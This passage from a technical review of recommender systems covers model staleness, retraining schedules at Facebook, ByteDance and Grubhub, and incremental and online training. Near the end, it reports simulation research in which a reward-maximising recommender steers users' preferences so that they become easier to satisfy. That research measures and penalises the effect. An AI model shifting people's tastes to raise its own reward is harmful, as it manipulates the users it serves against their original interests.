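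Several of the losses above occurred in models of the second kind. Ludewig and colleagues' recommenders use the person's actions in the current session, although the simplest uses only the last item. The Spotify model uses up to 100 events at a time, along with a stored representation of each user. The accuracy of these models fell even with fresh input. LightGCN and NGCF use stored lists for users, so their curves show the combined effect of ageing in those lists and in everything else.

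*SCaLRec* (2026) comes closer to isolating the loss of accuracy from using a stored list. In the systems it examines, a large language model on a server computes a numerical summary of the user's interests, which the user's device saves and reuses for later requests. Using data from the location-sharing service Foursquare, the researchers replaced the current summary with older and older ones while keeping the items to be ranked the same. Accuracy fell steadily with the age of the summary, and fell faster when the list of candidate items was equally old.

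An outdated summary of a user's history can still be better than none. *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long Term User Interest Via Personalization* (2026) describes a model that compresses a user's older history once, keeps the result, and combines it with the latest 256 events. It predicted better than HSTU did with the latest 256 events alone, and its lead didn't shrink as the summary grew older. Old behaviour evidently still contains information about a person that recent behaviour doesn't, as it did in Alibaba's long shopping histories. The comparison doesn't show that the summary stays accurate, because HSTU had no older history to use.

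A third design, presented in *RaSeRec* (2024), searches a memory of past behaviour for relevant sequences before it makes a prediction. Engineers can add new behaviour to this memory without retraining the model. When the researchers removed the newest 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the memory, accuracy fell in all but a few cases. Removing entries makes the memory smaller as well as older, so some of the loss may come from its size.

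### Language models that read recent examples

Updating the input instead of the model is especially attractive for recommenders built on large language models, because retraining them is expensive. A language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Personalization for LLM-based Recommendation with Customized In-Context Learning*, tested whether recent examples of a user's choices could replace retraining.

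The researchers divided Amazon reviews into ten consecutive periods, trained each model on the first five to predict whether a user would give an item a high rating, and tested it on the tenth. The book reviews cover 2017 and the film reviews 2014 to 2016. If the periods were equally long, the models were about five to six months out of date for books and 14 to 18 months for films. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the first nine periods.

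Their own method, RecICL, includes the user's four most recent choices and the outcome of each as examples in the prompt. It does this both in training and in use, because ordinary training on recommendation data tends to weaken a language model's ability to learn from examples. In the table, matrix factorization and SASRec are conventional recommenders, and TALLRec is a language model trained on recommendation data in the ordinary way.

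| Model | Books: AUC when frozen | Books: gain from updating | Films: AUC when frozen | Films: gain from updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.619 | 0.088 | 0.590 | 0.157 |
| SASRec | 0.573 | 0.113 | 0.655 | 0.103 |
| TALLRec | 0.701 | 0.043 | 0.742 | 0.039 |
| TALLRec with recent examples | 0.729 | 0.021 | 0.776 | 0.029 |
| RecICL | 0.840 | 0.003 | 0.915 | 0.006 |

Adding recent examples to the prompt of the frozen TALLRec raised its AUC by 0.029 for books and 0.035 for films, about two-thirds of the gain from retraining for books and nine-tenths for films. Part of the gain from retraining comes from having nearly twice as much training data, so the model's age alone could account for less of the loss.

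RecICL did far better, but most of its advantage can't come from correcting for the model's age. An updated TALLRec would have reached 0.743 for books, while the frozen RecICL reached 0.840. RecICL was also clearly ahead in the sixth period, right after training ended. The examples evidently help the model use information about each person that the ordinary version uses poorly. Some of that information may be how readily someone gives high ratings, which Koren's work on film ratings showed is easily confused with taste.

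Recency mattered, since four examples chosen at random from the user's past did not always give better results than no examples. The first recent example brought the largest improvement, and each further one added less while making predictions slower. The experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters, which takes little compute to retrain for a language model, so the savings in retraining would matter more for larger models.

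LinkedIn reported a similar pattern with a much larger model. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) describes a language model with 150 billion parameters that takes a member's profile and past actions as text and predicts, for example, whether the member will apply for a job. On test data from progressively later periods, its accuracy fell less than that of the company's other models. The researchers attribute this to the recent behaviour in its prompt. But the model also takes job descriptions as text, so new vacancies are less of a problem for it than for a model that identifies each job only by a number. The company's own tests, on a system not yet in production, don't separate these two explanations.

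Chat assistants that store earlier conversations also combine frozen parameters with new input. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests them on more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 conversations each, in which a user's circumstances and preferences change. The assistant has to choose the response that fits the user as they are now. Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and o1, were right about half the time. *LongMemEval* (2024) also includes questions about personal facts that the user has since updated. The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced those tested, but they show that a model can have the latest information in its prompt and still not use it. Simulated users tend to state their preferences in words, which makes a change easier to detect than it would be from clicks.

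### The losses side by side

The table brings together the main results. Those marked "history" come from models that newer designs have since overtaken.

| Source | Data | Age of the frozen model | Loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2014 (history) | Facebook ads | One week | Normalized entropy about 1% higher | Daily training |
| Ludewig and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Shopping | Up to 10 days | 2–8% fewer hits | Daily retraining |
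| Ludewig and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Songs on Twitter | Up to 10 days | 18–50% fewer hits | Daily retraining |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Amazon books | Up to 6 months | Recall lower but above zero | Earlier months |
| Bao and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Amazon books, TALLRec | About 5–6 months | AUC 0.043 lower | Updated model |
| *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders*, 2026 | Spotify | 1 month | NDCG 8% lower | Initial score |
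| Same | Spotify | 3 years | NDCG 31% lower | Initial score |
| *SAGE-PAIR*, 2026 | Clicks | 1 day | AUC 0.006 lower, NDCG 0.003 higher | Previous day |

Some models lost more accuracy in ten days on the Twitter music log than the Spotify model did in three years. The difference is far too large to come from the listeners' tastes alone. The Twitter log is tiny, its losses are measured against a model trained on data that included the previous day's sessions, and the Spotify model was trained on seven years of listening.

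### What fresh input cannot repair

Giving a model the latest clicks doesn't help it recommend items for which it has no learned parameters. In the log behind *SAGE-PAIR*, only 29 per cent of the items on 28 May had also appeared on 27 May, although the mix of broad categories hardly changed. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports that in a commercial service's log, the distribution of clicks over items moved steadily away from that of a fixed reference day, without levelling off. The paper attributes this to constant turnover among both items and users, which would shift the distribution even if each person's taste stayed the same.

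Describing items by their content helps with new ones, but many recent recommenders also rely on codes learned from behaviour. They give each item a short sequence of codes, with similar codes for items chosen by the same people. The model recommends an item by generating its codes one after another. *Drift-Aware Continual Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out that new items can get the same codes as existing ones, because the system that assigns the codes was not trained on the new items.

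A click on an old item can also come to mean something different. Suppose that only keen cooks read the magazine's article on sourdough in 2019, but in the spring of 2020 half the readers are stuck at home and try baking bread. When Nadia clicks on the article, a model frozen in 2019 will recommend difficult recipes. The model receives her click correctly and immediately, but it interprets the click using outdated patterns learned from earlier readers. The same could happen if the magazine began to open the next article automatically, since an opened article would then be much weaker evidence of a reader's interests.

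Baikalov, Bagautdinov and Muravyov (2026), in *Mitigating Collaborative Semantic ID Staleness in Generative Retrieval*, measured the effect of outdated item codes. They divided each of three logs into ten consecutive blocks, trained a model on the first eight, continued its training on the ninth, and tested it on the tenth. They compared a version in which items kept their old codes with one in which they recalculated the codes to include behaviour from the ninth block. They tested only items that already had old codes, so new items did not affect the result.

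The score is Recall@500, the share of a user's later choices that appeared among 500 candidates.

| Log | Old codes | New codes | New codes matched to the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Yambda (music) | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| VK-LSVD (short videos) | 0.351 | not listed here | 0.410 |

Replacing the old codes with the matched ones improved accuracy by 17 per cent on the short-video log and by 7 and 5 per cent on the other two. Every version had already been trained on fresh behaviour from the ninth block, so the versions with old codes were still losing accuracy because of what the codes meant. Some of the gain may have come from the new codes drawing on more data.

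New codes alone made the results slightly worse on the first two logs because the model had learned the old ones. If code 17 used to mean skin cream and now means shampoo, the model has to relearn what the code means. Baikalov and colleagues therefore counted how many items had moved from each old code to each new one, and renamed the new codes so that as many items as possible kept their old codes. The model could then continue training from where it had stopped.

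Bao and colleagues had the same problem with BinLLM, a language model that also receives lists of numbers from a conventional recommender. When they updated the recommender but left the language model frozen, the AUC for books fell from 0.779 to 0.666, because the language model had learned to interpret the old numbers.

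## How often deployed systems are retrained, and by what method

Companies that have published their retraining schedules update their models at intervals from about a minute to several years. The interval depends on how fast people's tastes change, but also on the price of computing, the number of new items and the money at stake. A company can therefore shorten its interval a great deal without any change in its users.

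### Published intervals

*Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) lists how often Facebook trained the models behind seven services, only some of which make recommendations. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses to update its models within minutes. The first table shows what the two companies did.

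| Company and product | Interval in use | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, recommendations and ads | Numbers for individual users and items about every minute, the rest daily | 2022 | Liu, Zou and colleagues |
| Facebook, search | Hourly | 2018 | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| Facebook, spam and anomaly detection | More than once a day | 2018 | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| Facebook, News Feed ranking | Daily, plus continuous online training | 2018 | Hazelwood and colleagues |
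| Facebook, translation and speech recognition | Weekly | 2018 | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| Facebook, image understanding | Every few months | 2018 | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| Facebook, general face recognition model | Every few years | 2018 | Hazelwood and colleagues |

The companies may have changed these schedules since then, but in 2025 Gusak and colleagues gave a retraining interval in the same range for sequential recommenders, a day or a week.

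A deployed model's training data is older than the interval between training runs. Facebook trained its search models hourly, but each run took a few hours, so the runs must have overlapped and a new model's data was already hours old when it went live.

Companies have also tested retraining intervals without necessarily adopting them. *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) reports one such test at an American food delivery service, which measured how often recommendations led to an order (the purchase-through rate).

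| Test | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads | Day-old model against hour-old model | Measurably worse, no figure given | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| Grubhub restaurants | Weekly retraining against none | Purchase-through rate 2.5% higher | Egg |
| Grubhub restaurants | Daily retraining against none | Purchase-through rate 20.3% higher | Egg |
| Public log of ad clicks | Updates every 5 hours, 1 hour or 30 minutes against none | AUC higher by 0.0024, 0.0034 or 0.0037 | Liu, Zou and colleagues |
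| ByteDance ads, live | Online training against periodic training | AUC 14–18% higher | Liu, Zou and colleagues |

The Facebook result came from disaster planning. The company wanted to know what would happen if it could not train its models for a week, a month or six months, and found that for ads the damage began within hours.

On the public log, ByteDance's researchers trained a model on five days of clicks and then updated it over the next two days. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one raised the average AUC by 0.0012, and shortening it again to half an hour added only 0.0002.

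The live test gave a far larger gain, but it is hard to interpret because Liu, Zou and colleagues don't say how old the periodically trained model was. That model's disadvantage fluctuated over the seven days but did not grow. The company may have retrained it during the week, or it may already have lost most of the accuracy it was going to lose.

### Full retraining

In full retraining, engineers fit every parameter to old and new data together, using either the whole log up to a cut-off date or a training window within it. They check the new model on recent held-out data before it replaces the old one. Some teams start from random parameter values, but according to *How to Retrain Recommender System?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2020), the most common practice in industry is to start from the previous model's parameters and train on the whole log.

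Suppose Nadia's magazine retrains its model every Sunday and training takes twelve hours. A click she makes just before the cut-off changes the parameters half a day later, while one just after it takes seven and a half days. The average delay is four days. If the model computes her interests from her latest clicks, it can still use each click as input immediately.

Retraining from scratch is simple and hard to break, but most of the work is repetition. In early 2021, a typical training job at Grubhub took about three hours on 30 days of data, using a rented machine that cost $12 an hour. Running it daily cost about $1,080 a month, and each run reused 29 days of data from the previous run. If a company trains on the whole log instead of a recent window, the cost also rises with every retraining.

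### Incremental updates and forgetting

An incremental update continues training the existing model on new data only. Each run is short, so a company can retrain more often, which shortens the delay before new data is used. Training on one new day of data instead of thirty days cuts the amount of data by a factor of 30. Egg reports that Grubhub's costs fell by a factor of 45 after it switched, so the old system may have used a window longer than thirty days, or other savings may have contributed.

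In a test on 80 days of Grubhub data, the incrementally updated model learned faster than one retrained from scratch every day and reached a slightly higher accuracy. In a live test after the switch, the purchase-through rate was about 20 per cent above a baseline that Egg doesn't specify. If that baseline was a model without retraining, the new method did no better than daily full retraining had, and its only benefit was lower cost.

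New items are a problem for incremental updates, because the model has no learned values for a restaurant that opened yesterday and is not retrained from scratch. Grubhub assigns every restaurant to one of about three million slots by a fixed rule that also works for restaurants that don't exist yet. However, about 7 per cent of restaurants share a slot, and therefore the same learned values, with another restaurant, so diners who like one affect the recommendations for the other.

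The greater danger of incremental updates is that the model loses what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose Nadia has read about astronomy for five years, but in the week of an election she clicks only on politics. A full retraining includes that week along with about 260 others, while an incremental update trains only on that week, and each training step moves her list of numbers further towards politics. Forgetting also affects articles that nobody opened that week, because their numbers stay the same while the rest of the model changes.

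A common remedy is to mix a sample of old interactions into the new data. Ji and colleagues describe a method called SPMF that is more likely to keep interactions the model predicts badly, on the grounds that it needs more training on them. Their own method instead extracts long-term preferences from the old model, learns recent ones from the new data, and discourages overlap between the two so that neither overwrites the other.

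### Learning how to combine the old model with the new data

Zhang and colleagues' method, Sequential Meta-Learning, retrains a model without using old interactions. They argue that the old model has already learned what was useful in the old data, so they combine its parameters with those of a model trained on the new data.

The simplest combination is a weighted average:

W_t = α · W_(t−1) + (1 − α) · Ŵ_t

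Here W_(t−1) is the old parameters, Ŵ_t is the parameters learned from the new data, and α is the weight given to the old ones. If Nadia's old list is (0.9, 0.1), her new one is (0.3, 0.7) and α is 0.5, the combined list is (0.6, 0.4). But a single α gives the old value the same weight for every number in her list, although some numbers may describe lasting interests and others passing ones.

Zhang and colleagues replace the average with a small neural network. For each position in the list, the network receives the old number, the new number and a scaled product of the two. It can learn, for example, to subtract the old number from the new. For Nadia, this gives −0.6 and +0.6, which shows the direction in which her tastes are moving. Further layers combine the results for all positions into a finished list. All users share one such network and all items share another, so both can learn from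 millions of examples.

The researchers train the network so that the combined model predicts the next period well. Suppose the magazine updates every week and week 9 has just ended.

1. With the combining network fixed, the system adjusts the parameters for week 8 until the combined model predicts the clicks of week 8 well.
2. With those parameters fixed, it adjusts the combining network until the combined model predicts the clicks of week 9 well.
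3. It repeats both steps until they stop helping, then uses the improved network to combine the existing model with parameters learned from week 9. The result serves readers in week 10.

The network thus practises on a past week whose outcome is known. It never uses clicks from the week it will have to predict.

The researchers tested the method on reviews from Yelp and clicks from the Norwegian news site Adressa. The table shows Recall@20, computed by ranking each item a user chose against 999 others.

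| Method | Yelp | Adressa | Seconds per update on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.414 | 0.163 | 1,458–1,749 |
| New data only | 0.353 | 0.378 | 34–35 |
| New data and a sample of old data (SPMF) | 0.375 | 0.365 | not given |
| Sequential Meta-Learning | 0.475 | 0.450 | 89–91 |

Old data helped on Yelp but hurt on the news site, which fits the results of the training-window experiments. Sequential Meta-Learning did best on both and took about an eighteenth as long as full retraining. Training the combining network on the current period instead of the next one lowered accuracy by 19 per cent on one log and 35 per cent on the other, so training on the next period accounts for much of the gain. Freezing the network during the test period reduced it by 8 to 9 per cent, so the rule for combining old and new also goes out of date.

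On Yelp, the method's gain over full retraining came mainly from new users and new items. The two methods were about equally accurate when established users chose established items. Zhang and colleagues take the gain as a sign that their method adapts quickly to short-term interests, but new users have no earlier tastes in the log that could have changed. The method seems better at learning about new users and items, with little sign that it follows changing tastes more closely.

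The experiment was offline and used a basic factor model. Each update on Yelp covered about three months of data, far longer than a large company is likely to wait between updates. Caser, a sequential recommender updated in the ordinary way on new data only, came within 7 per cent of Sequential Meta-Learning on both logs. A better model can therefore improve results nearly as much as a better retraining method.

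### Online training at ByteDance

Online training updates a model almost continuously. ByteDance's system first trains a model on stored data. After deployment, a second copy keeps learning from users' actions as they come in, and the system regularly sends that copy's updated parameters to the servers that make the recommendations.

The models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute. Nearly all of this is lists of numbers for individual users, items and other categories, and only a small fraction of the lists change in a given minute. The system records which lists have changed and copies only those. If 100,000 lists of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes. It copies the rest of the model, the neural network weights that all predictions share, once a day when traffic is lowest.

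The serving model therefore combines lists from a minute ago with shared weights that can be a day old. Liu, Zou and colleagues saw no obvious loss from this. They explain that the shared weights change slowly because every example helps train them, while any one list receives few examples. BinLLM, the language model in the previous section, lost a lot of accuracy when its two parts differed in age, but that gap was months.

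To save memory, the system leaves out users and items that have appeared only a few times, and deletes lists that have been inactive for a set period. This also discards information about long-term interests, so the system may treat someone who returns after a long absence as a new user, even if their tastes have not changed.

#### Purchases that arrive days later

A click follows a recommendation within seconds, but a purchase can take days. Suppose Nadia sees an ad for running shoes on Monday and buys them on Thursday. To train on this purchase, the system needs a record of the data it had about her on Monday. By Thursday she may have read five reviews of the shoes, and a model trained on Thursday's data would rely on information it won't have when it chooses an ad.

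ByteDance's system gives every request a unique key and stores the data it used for that request, first in memory and later on disk. When the user makes a purchase, the system uses the key to join the purchase to the stored data.

Operators also have to choose how long to wait before counting an ad as unsuccessful. If 1,000 people see an ad, 10 of them buy the product the same day and another 10 within a week, a model that counts after one day learns a purchase rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. Waiting a week gives the right rate but makes the data a week old, and updating the parameters every minute doesn't remove this trade-off. The error also varies by product, because people decide about a pizza faster than about a sofa, so a model trained on very fresh data will tend to favour products that people buy quickly.

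#### When something goes wrong

Unlike a model retrained weekly, a model that changes every minute has no finished version that engineers can test before release. Egg notes that ideas such as tuning and convergence, the point at which further training stops helping, also become less clear. Grubhub therefore trains its model offline until it converges, replays past updates in a simulator, and only then lets it learn online.

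Bad data also reaches users faster with online training. Suppose a fault makes the magazine record every article it shows as clicked for twenty minutes. Daily training leaves time to notice the fault before the next run, but an online model will have learned from the false clicks before anyone looks.

ByteDance saves a copy of the training parameters only once a day, so a machine failure can wipe out up to a day of learning on that machine. Liu, Zou and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 machines and a daily failure rate of 0.01 per cent, one machine fails every ten days. With 15 million daily users, that machine would hold the parameters for about 15,000 of them. They observed almost no loss of quality from saving so rarely. This is poor evidence that a day-old model is good enough, because losing a day of learning for one user in a thousand hardly affects the average.

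### Algorithms that keep and algorithms that adapt

The same retraining schedule can have different effects on different algorithms. In their Goodreads experiment, Lavoura and colleagues compared each algorithm's plasticity (its gain from retraining) with its stability, or how well the retrained model still does on the old data:

stability = 1 − (S_old model − S_retrained model)

where both accuracy scores come from the old test data. A value of 1 means that retraining cost nothing there, and a value above 1 means that it helped.

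Of the three algorithms, the neighbourhood method, which recommends what similar readers liked, had the highest stability (1.04) and the lowest plasticity. The latent factor model had the lowest stability (0.99) and the highest plasticity. Lavoura and colleagues suggest that a neighbourhood method essentially memorises interactions, so it adds new ones without replacing old ones. A factor model must fit everything into the same short lists of numbers, where a new pattern can displace an old one.

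They see a possible trade-off between plasticity and stability, and suggest that news services may need more plasticity and book services more stability. The evidence for a trade-off is thin. The third algorithm, a neural model, adapted nearly as well as the factor model without losing accuracy on old data. The factor model's loss amounts to about 16 of 1,488 readers, each with one test book, and could easily be due to chance. The retrained models also learned from both years together, which makes forgetting less likely than in an incremental update.

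### The cheapest interval

A company that knows what retraining costs and what an ageing model costs can work out how often to retrain. Suppose each retraining costs c, and that a model t days old loses the company a · t per day compared with a fresh one. Over an interval of T days, the losses add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one retraining and dividing by T gives the average cost per day:

C(T) = c/T + aT/2

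The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + a/2, is zero:

T* = √(2c/a)

If a retraining costs $200 and the daily loss grows by $4 each day, the best interval is √(400/4) = 10 days.

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Ageing, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $200 | $2 | $202 |
| 5 days | $40 | $10 | $50 |
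| 10 days | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 20 days | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 30 days | $7 | $60 | $67 |

The two parts are equal at the best interval. A moderate error in choosing the interval doesn't matter much, since halving or doubling the best interval raises the sum of the two parts by only a quarter.

The formula assumes that loss grows linearly with a model's age, which the Grubhub results put in doubt. A model retrained weekly is 3.5 days old on average, and one retrained daily is half a day old. If loss did grow linearly, the difference of 17.8 percentage points between the two schedules would mean a loss of about 6 points per day. Weekly retraining beat no retraining by only 2.5 points, so the model that was never retrained would have been only about 0.4 days older on average, and the test would have lasted only about eight days. Egg doesn't report the test's length, but if it was longer, most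 of the loss must have come in the first few days of a model's life. Weekly retraining would then be a poor choice, because the company would pay for it and still have a stale model for most of the week.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, point out that companies usually have to decide when to retrain from a few observations, without knowing how the data will change or how much harm the change will do. Companies also have to estimate the cost of poor predictions relative to the cost of retraining.

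In *Scheduling on a budget*, Verachtert, Jeunen and Goethals (2023) question updating models at fixed intervals. They ask when a service should update its model if its budget limits the number of updates. Their simplest rule updates the model after a set number of events. If the magazine gets 60,000 clicks a day and its budget allows six updates, it updates the model after every 10,000 clicks. That many clicks may take an hour to arrive in the evening, but most of the night to arrive after that.

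A second rule gives more weight to surprising clicks by adding 1 divided by the model's score for the clicked article to a running total. A click on an article scored 0.8 adds 1.25, while a click on one scored 0.1 adds 10. The service updates the model once the total passes a threshold. A third rule regularly retrains a model that takes very little compute, such as a list of recently popular items, and updates the more compute-intensive model when the simpler one's recommendations have changed enough.

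In their measurements, the best schedule depended heavily on the service. Models for news sites went stale within hours. Updating them twice an hour was clearly better than once every four hours, but a third update per hour made no significant difference. At an online cosmetics shop, a week-old model still had 95 per cent of the accuracy of a fresh one, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.7. Many of the fresh model's recommendations were evidently different without being better, so a change in a model's output is a poor measure of a change in taste.

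### Why a short interval is weak evidence of changing taste

Two of Facebook's retraining schedules were unrelated to user taste. It retrained its translation models every week, although languages hardly change in that time. It also frequently retrained its models for detecting offensive content, because people kept finding new ways to get past them.

The cost formula gives two more reasons not to infer how fast tastes change from how often a company retrains. If retraining becomes 45 times cheaper, as it did at Grubhub, the best interval in the example falls from ten days to one and a half. If retraining costs the same but the service is so large that each day the model ages costs 100 times as much, the interval falls to one day. Users' tastes change equally fast in all these cases, so a company that updates every minute may do so because it is large and its updates are cheap.

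New items can force frequent updates even if nobody's taste changes. OpenMLSys' *Model Update*, part of an online textbook on machine learning systems, lists new users and items separately from shifting interests as reasons to update a model. Suppose the magazine's readers click only on articles from the past two days, and its model identifies articles by number. Three days after training, the model can't recommend any article they would click on. Ads have a similar problem when advertisers start new campaigns every hour, which may be why day-old models did worse at Facebook.

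Liu, Zou and colleagues justify ByteDance's updates by arguing that a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. Their experiments compare models that differ in everything they have learned since the last update, including new ads, new users and whatever is popular that hour. The experiments therefore don't measure how much of the gain comes from changes in individual users.

A better test would compare a frozen model with a retrained one only on established users choosing established items. Zhang and colleagues divided their Yelp results this way, but they were comparing two methods of retraining, so their results don't show how much less accurate a frozen model would have been. The test would also have to allow for changes in the items. If a restaurant hires a better chef and its regulars start coming twice as often, a retrained model will predict their visits better, even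 though they like the same food as before.

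## How much of the change the recommender itself causes

A recommender can change what people choose without changing what they like, because people choose only from what they see. A change in their choices may therefore come from a change in taste, in the items on offer or in the order the service shows them. Because these causes can leave the same record in the log, telling them apart is an identification problem.

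### Fixed tastes, changing clicks

Suppose Nadia's magazine lists 200 articles for her in March, half on science and half on cookery, and she looks at all of them. She clicks on 20 per cent of the science articles and 10 per cent of the cookery articles, so science gets 20 of her 30 clicks. The table shows three ways science's share of her clicks could fall to a third by June.

| Month and cause | Articles seen (science, cookery) | Chance of a click (science, cookery) | Clicks (science, cookery) | Science's share of clicks |
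|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100, 100 | 20%, 10% | 20, 10 | 67% |
| June, more cookery on the page | 40, 160 | 20%, 10% | 8, 16 | 33% |
| June, most science at the bottom of the page | 25, 100 | 20%, 10% | 5, 10 | 33% |
| June, less interest in science | 100, 100 | 5%, 10% | 5, 10 | 33% |

In all three cases the total variation distance from March is 0.33, but Nadia's taste changed only in the last. In the first, cookery's share of the page rose from 50 to 80 per cent, either because the editors published more of it or because the recommender picked it more often. A record of the articles on each page would show this rise. It would not distinguish the second case from the third, because both pages listed 100 science articles, and in the second case Nadia never scrolled down to 75 of them.

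Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, separate the service's part from the user's with a simple formula:

items played = items recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate here is the share of recommended items that the user plays. The short-video app studied fills the screen with one video at a time, so users at least briefly consider everything it recommends. Even on this app, the conversion rate is an imperfect measure of taste. If the recommender gets better at picking cookery videos, a user will play more of those it shows her without liking cookery any more than before.

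### How exposure could change taste

A recommender might also change what people like. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three effects from psychology into rules for how a user's tastes change after a recommendation. A list of numbers, p, represents the user's tastes, and another list, v, represents the recommended item. The rules change p at a speed set by γ and leave v fixed.

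The first is mere exposure, the effect of familiarity seen earlier with new songs:

p_(t+1) = p_t + γ · (v_t − p_t)

If γ is 0.1 and the magazine shows Nadia an article with the list (0.1, 0.9), her own list moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.82, 0.18). After ten such articles it is (0.38, 0.62). The formula has the same form as the running average of genres that Sanna Passino and colleagues fitted to Spotify plays. Their average estimated taste from plays, whereas in this formula the content changes the taste, so we can't tell from a good fit which is happening.

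The second effect is operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has rewarded them:

p_(t+1) = p_t + γ · |s_t| · (sign(s_t) · v_t − p_t)

The surprise s_t is positive if the user liked the item more than her recent average and negative if she liked it less. A positive surprise pulls her list towards the item, and a negative one pushes it towards the opposite, −v_t.

The third is hedonic adaptation, in which people return to a baseline p* whatever the service shows them:

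p_(t+1) = p_t + γ · (p* − p_t)

The psychological evidence is strongest for the first and third effects. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of invented products with varying proportions. Each exposure raised their rating of a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation emphasised that the product was unfamiliar. In another experiment, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song. Operant conditioning is a theory of behaviour, so applying it to preferences requires an extra assumption.

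Curmei and colleagues simulated users who followed these rules, with up to 5,000 randomly generated items. The last column of the table adds other causes that could produce a similar pattern in a real log.

| Effect | Predicted pattern | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Ratings stay fairly steady even as the recommended content changes | Broad, fixed tastes |
| Operant conditioning | Ratings rise and fall in waves | Seasons, or tiring of particular items |
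| Hedonic adaptation | Preferences return to the baseline whatever the service recommends | A temporary change in the page, with fixed tastes |

The waves arise because enthusiasm raises expectations. A simulated user likes an item, gets more of the same and likes it even more, until her expectations catch up. After a small disappointment, her liking declines until she is bored, and a new interest eventually replaces the old one. Curmei and colleagues knew of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They called for tests against data from working recommenders but ran none, so these patterns remain predictions.

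In one of their simulations, a recommender kept pushing users further in the direction their tastes had last moved. When mere exposure changed users' tastes, this recommender achieved both higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard method that makes the best possible trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed. A service that tracked only ratings and variety would count the steering as an improvement.

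### Forecasting a recommender's influence

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before a company launches a new recommender, how it would change its users' preferences.

1. Collect histories of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
2. Assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. In theirs, the chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with how well it matches the user's current preferences.
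3. Train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from the history so far. Nobody can observe these directly, so training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the rule, predict the user's actual next choice.
4. Let the new recommender pick items for a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add it to the history and repeat. Many such runs show where preferences would tend to go.
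5. Compare the result with changes that the designers consider safe.

Carroll and colleagues used two safe baselines for comparison, the user's initial preferences and the preferences that would develop "naturally" if a recommender picked items at random. They then asked how much the user would have valued the chosen items with each of these sets of preferences instead of the ones the new recommender had produced.

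They tested several kinds of recommender. One optimised only for the next choice. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. A third was trained the same way, but with a penalty for moving users away from the safe preferences. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, measured by each set of preferences.

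| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term reward with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest with the users it had changed, but judged by their original tastes, those users would have got nothing out of its choices. The penalty removed most of this effect and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

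All these results come from simulated users, and the network was trained on simulated histories. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward steering, by making users with certain preferences more predictable. The results therefore show that the method can detect steering where it exists, but not how common steering is. The scores in the table also assume exact knowledge of how users change. With the learned model, the penalised recommender still did better, but the model estimated the long-term recommender's score on initial preferences as 1.28 instead of −0.08, which makes that recommender look less harmful than it was.

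With real users, the identification problem returns in step 2, because nobody can check directly whether the assumed rule separates preferences from choices correctly. Carroll and colleagues' estimates held up fairly well when they deliberately used a wrong rule, but they tested this only in simulation. Using a random feed as the natural baseline is also debatable. If mere exposure works as Curmei and colleagues model it, a random feed also influences users, by pulling them all towards the middle of the catalogue.

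### One boosted video and eight weeks of different feeds

In 2022, Luo and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment with real users, on one of China's biggest short-video platforms. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, it raised these videos in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared. Each of these users therefore got at most one boosted video, on a service that typically shows a person 400 videos a day.

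The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second received a reminder. During the campaign, the first group's night-time use was 14.75 per cent higher than the second's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Its total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six more weeks, and its night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

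Their feeds changed as well. The share of gaming videos among recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent of its original level, or about 0.15 percentage points, and stayed higher over the following eight weeks. Books lost 2.4 per cent of their share. Categories popular with fans of celebrity videos tended to gain the most. Conversion rates rose in almost all categories, but the increases did not follow that pattern.

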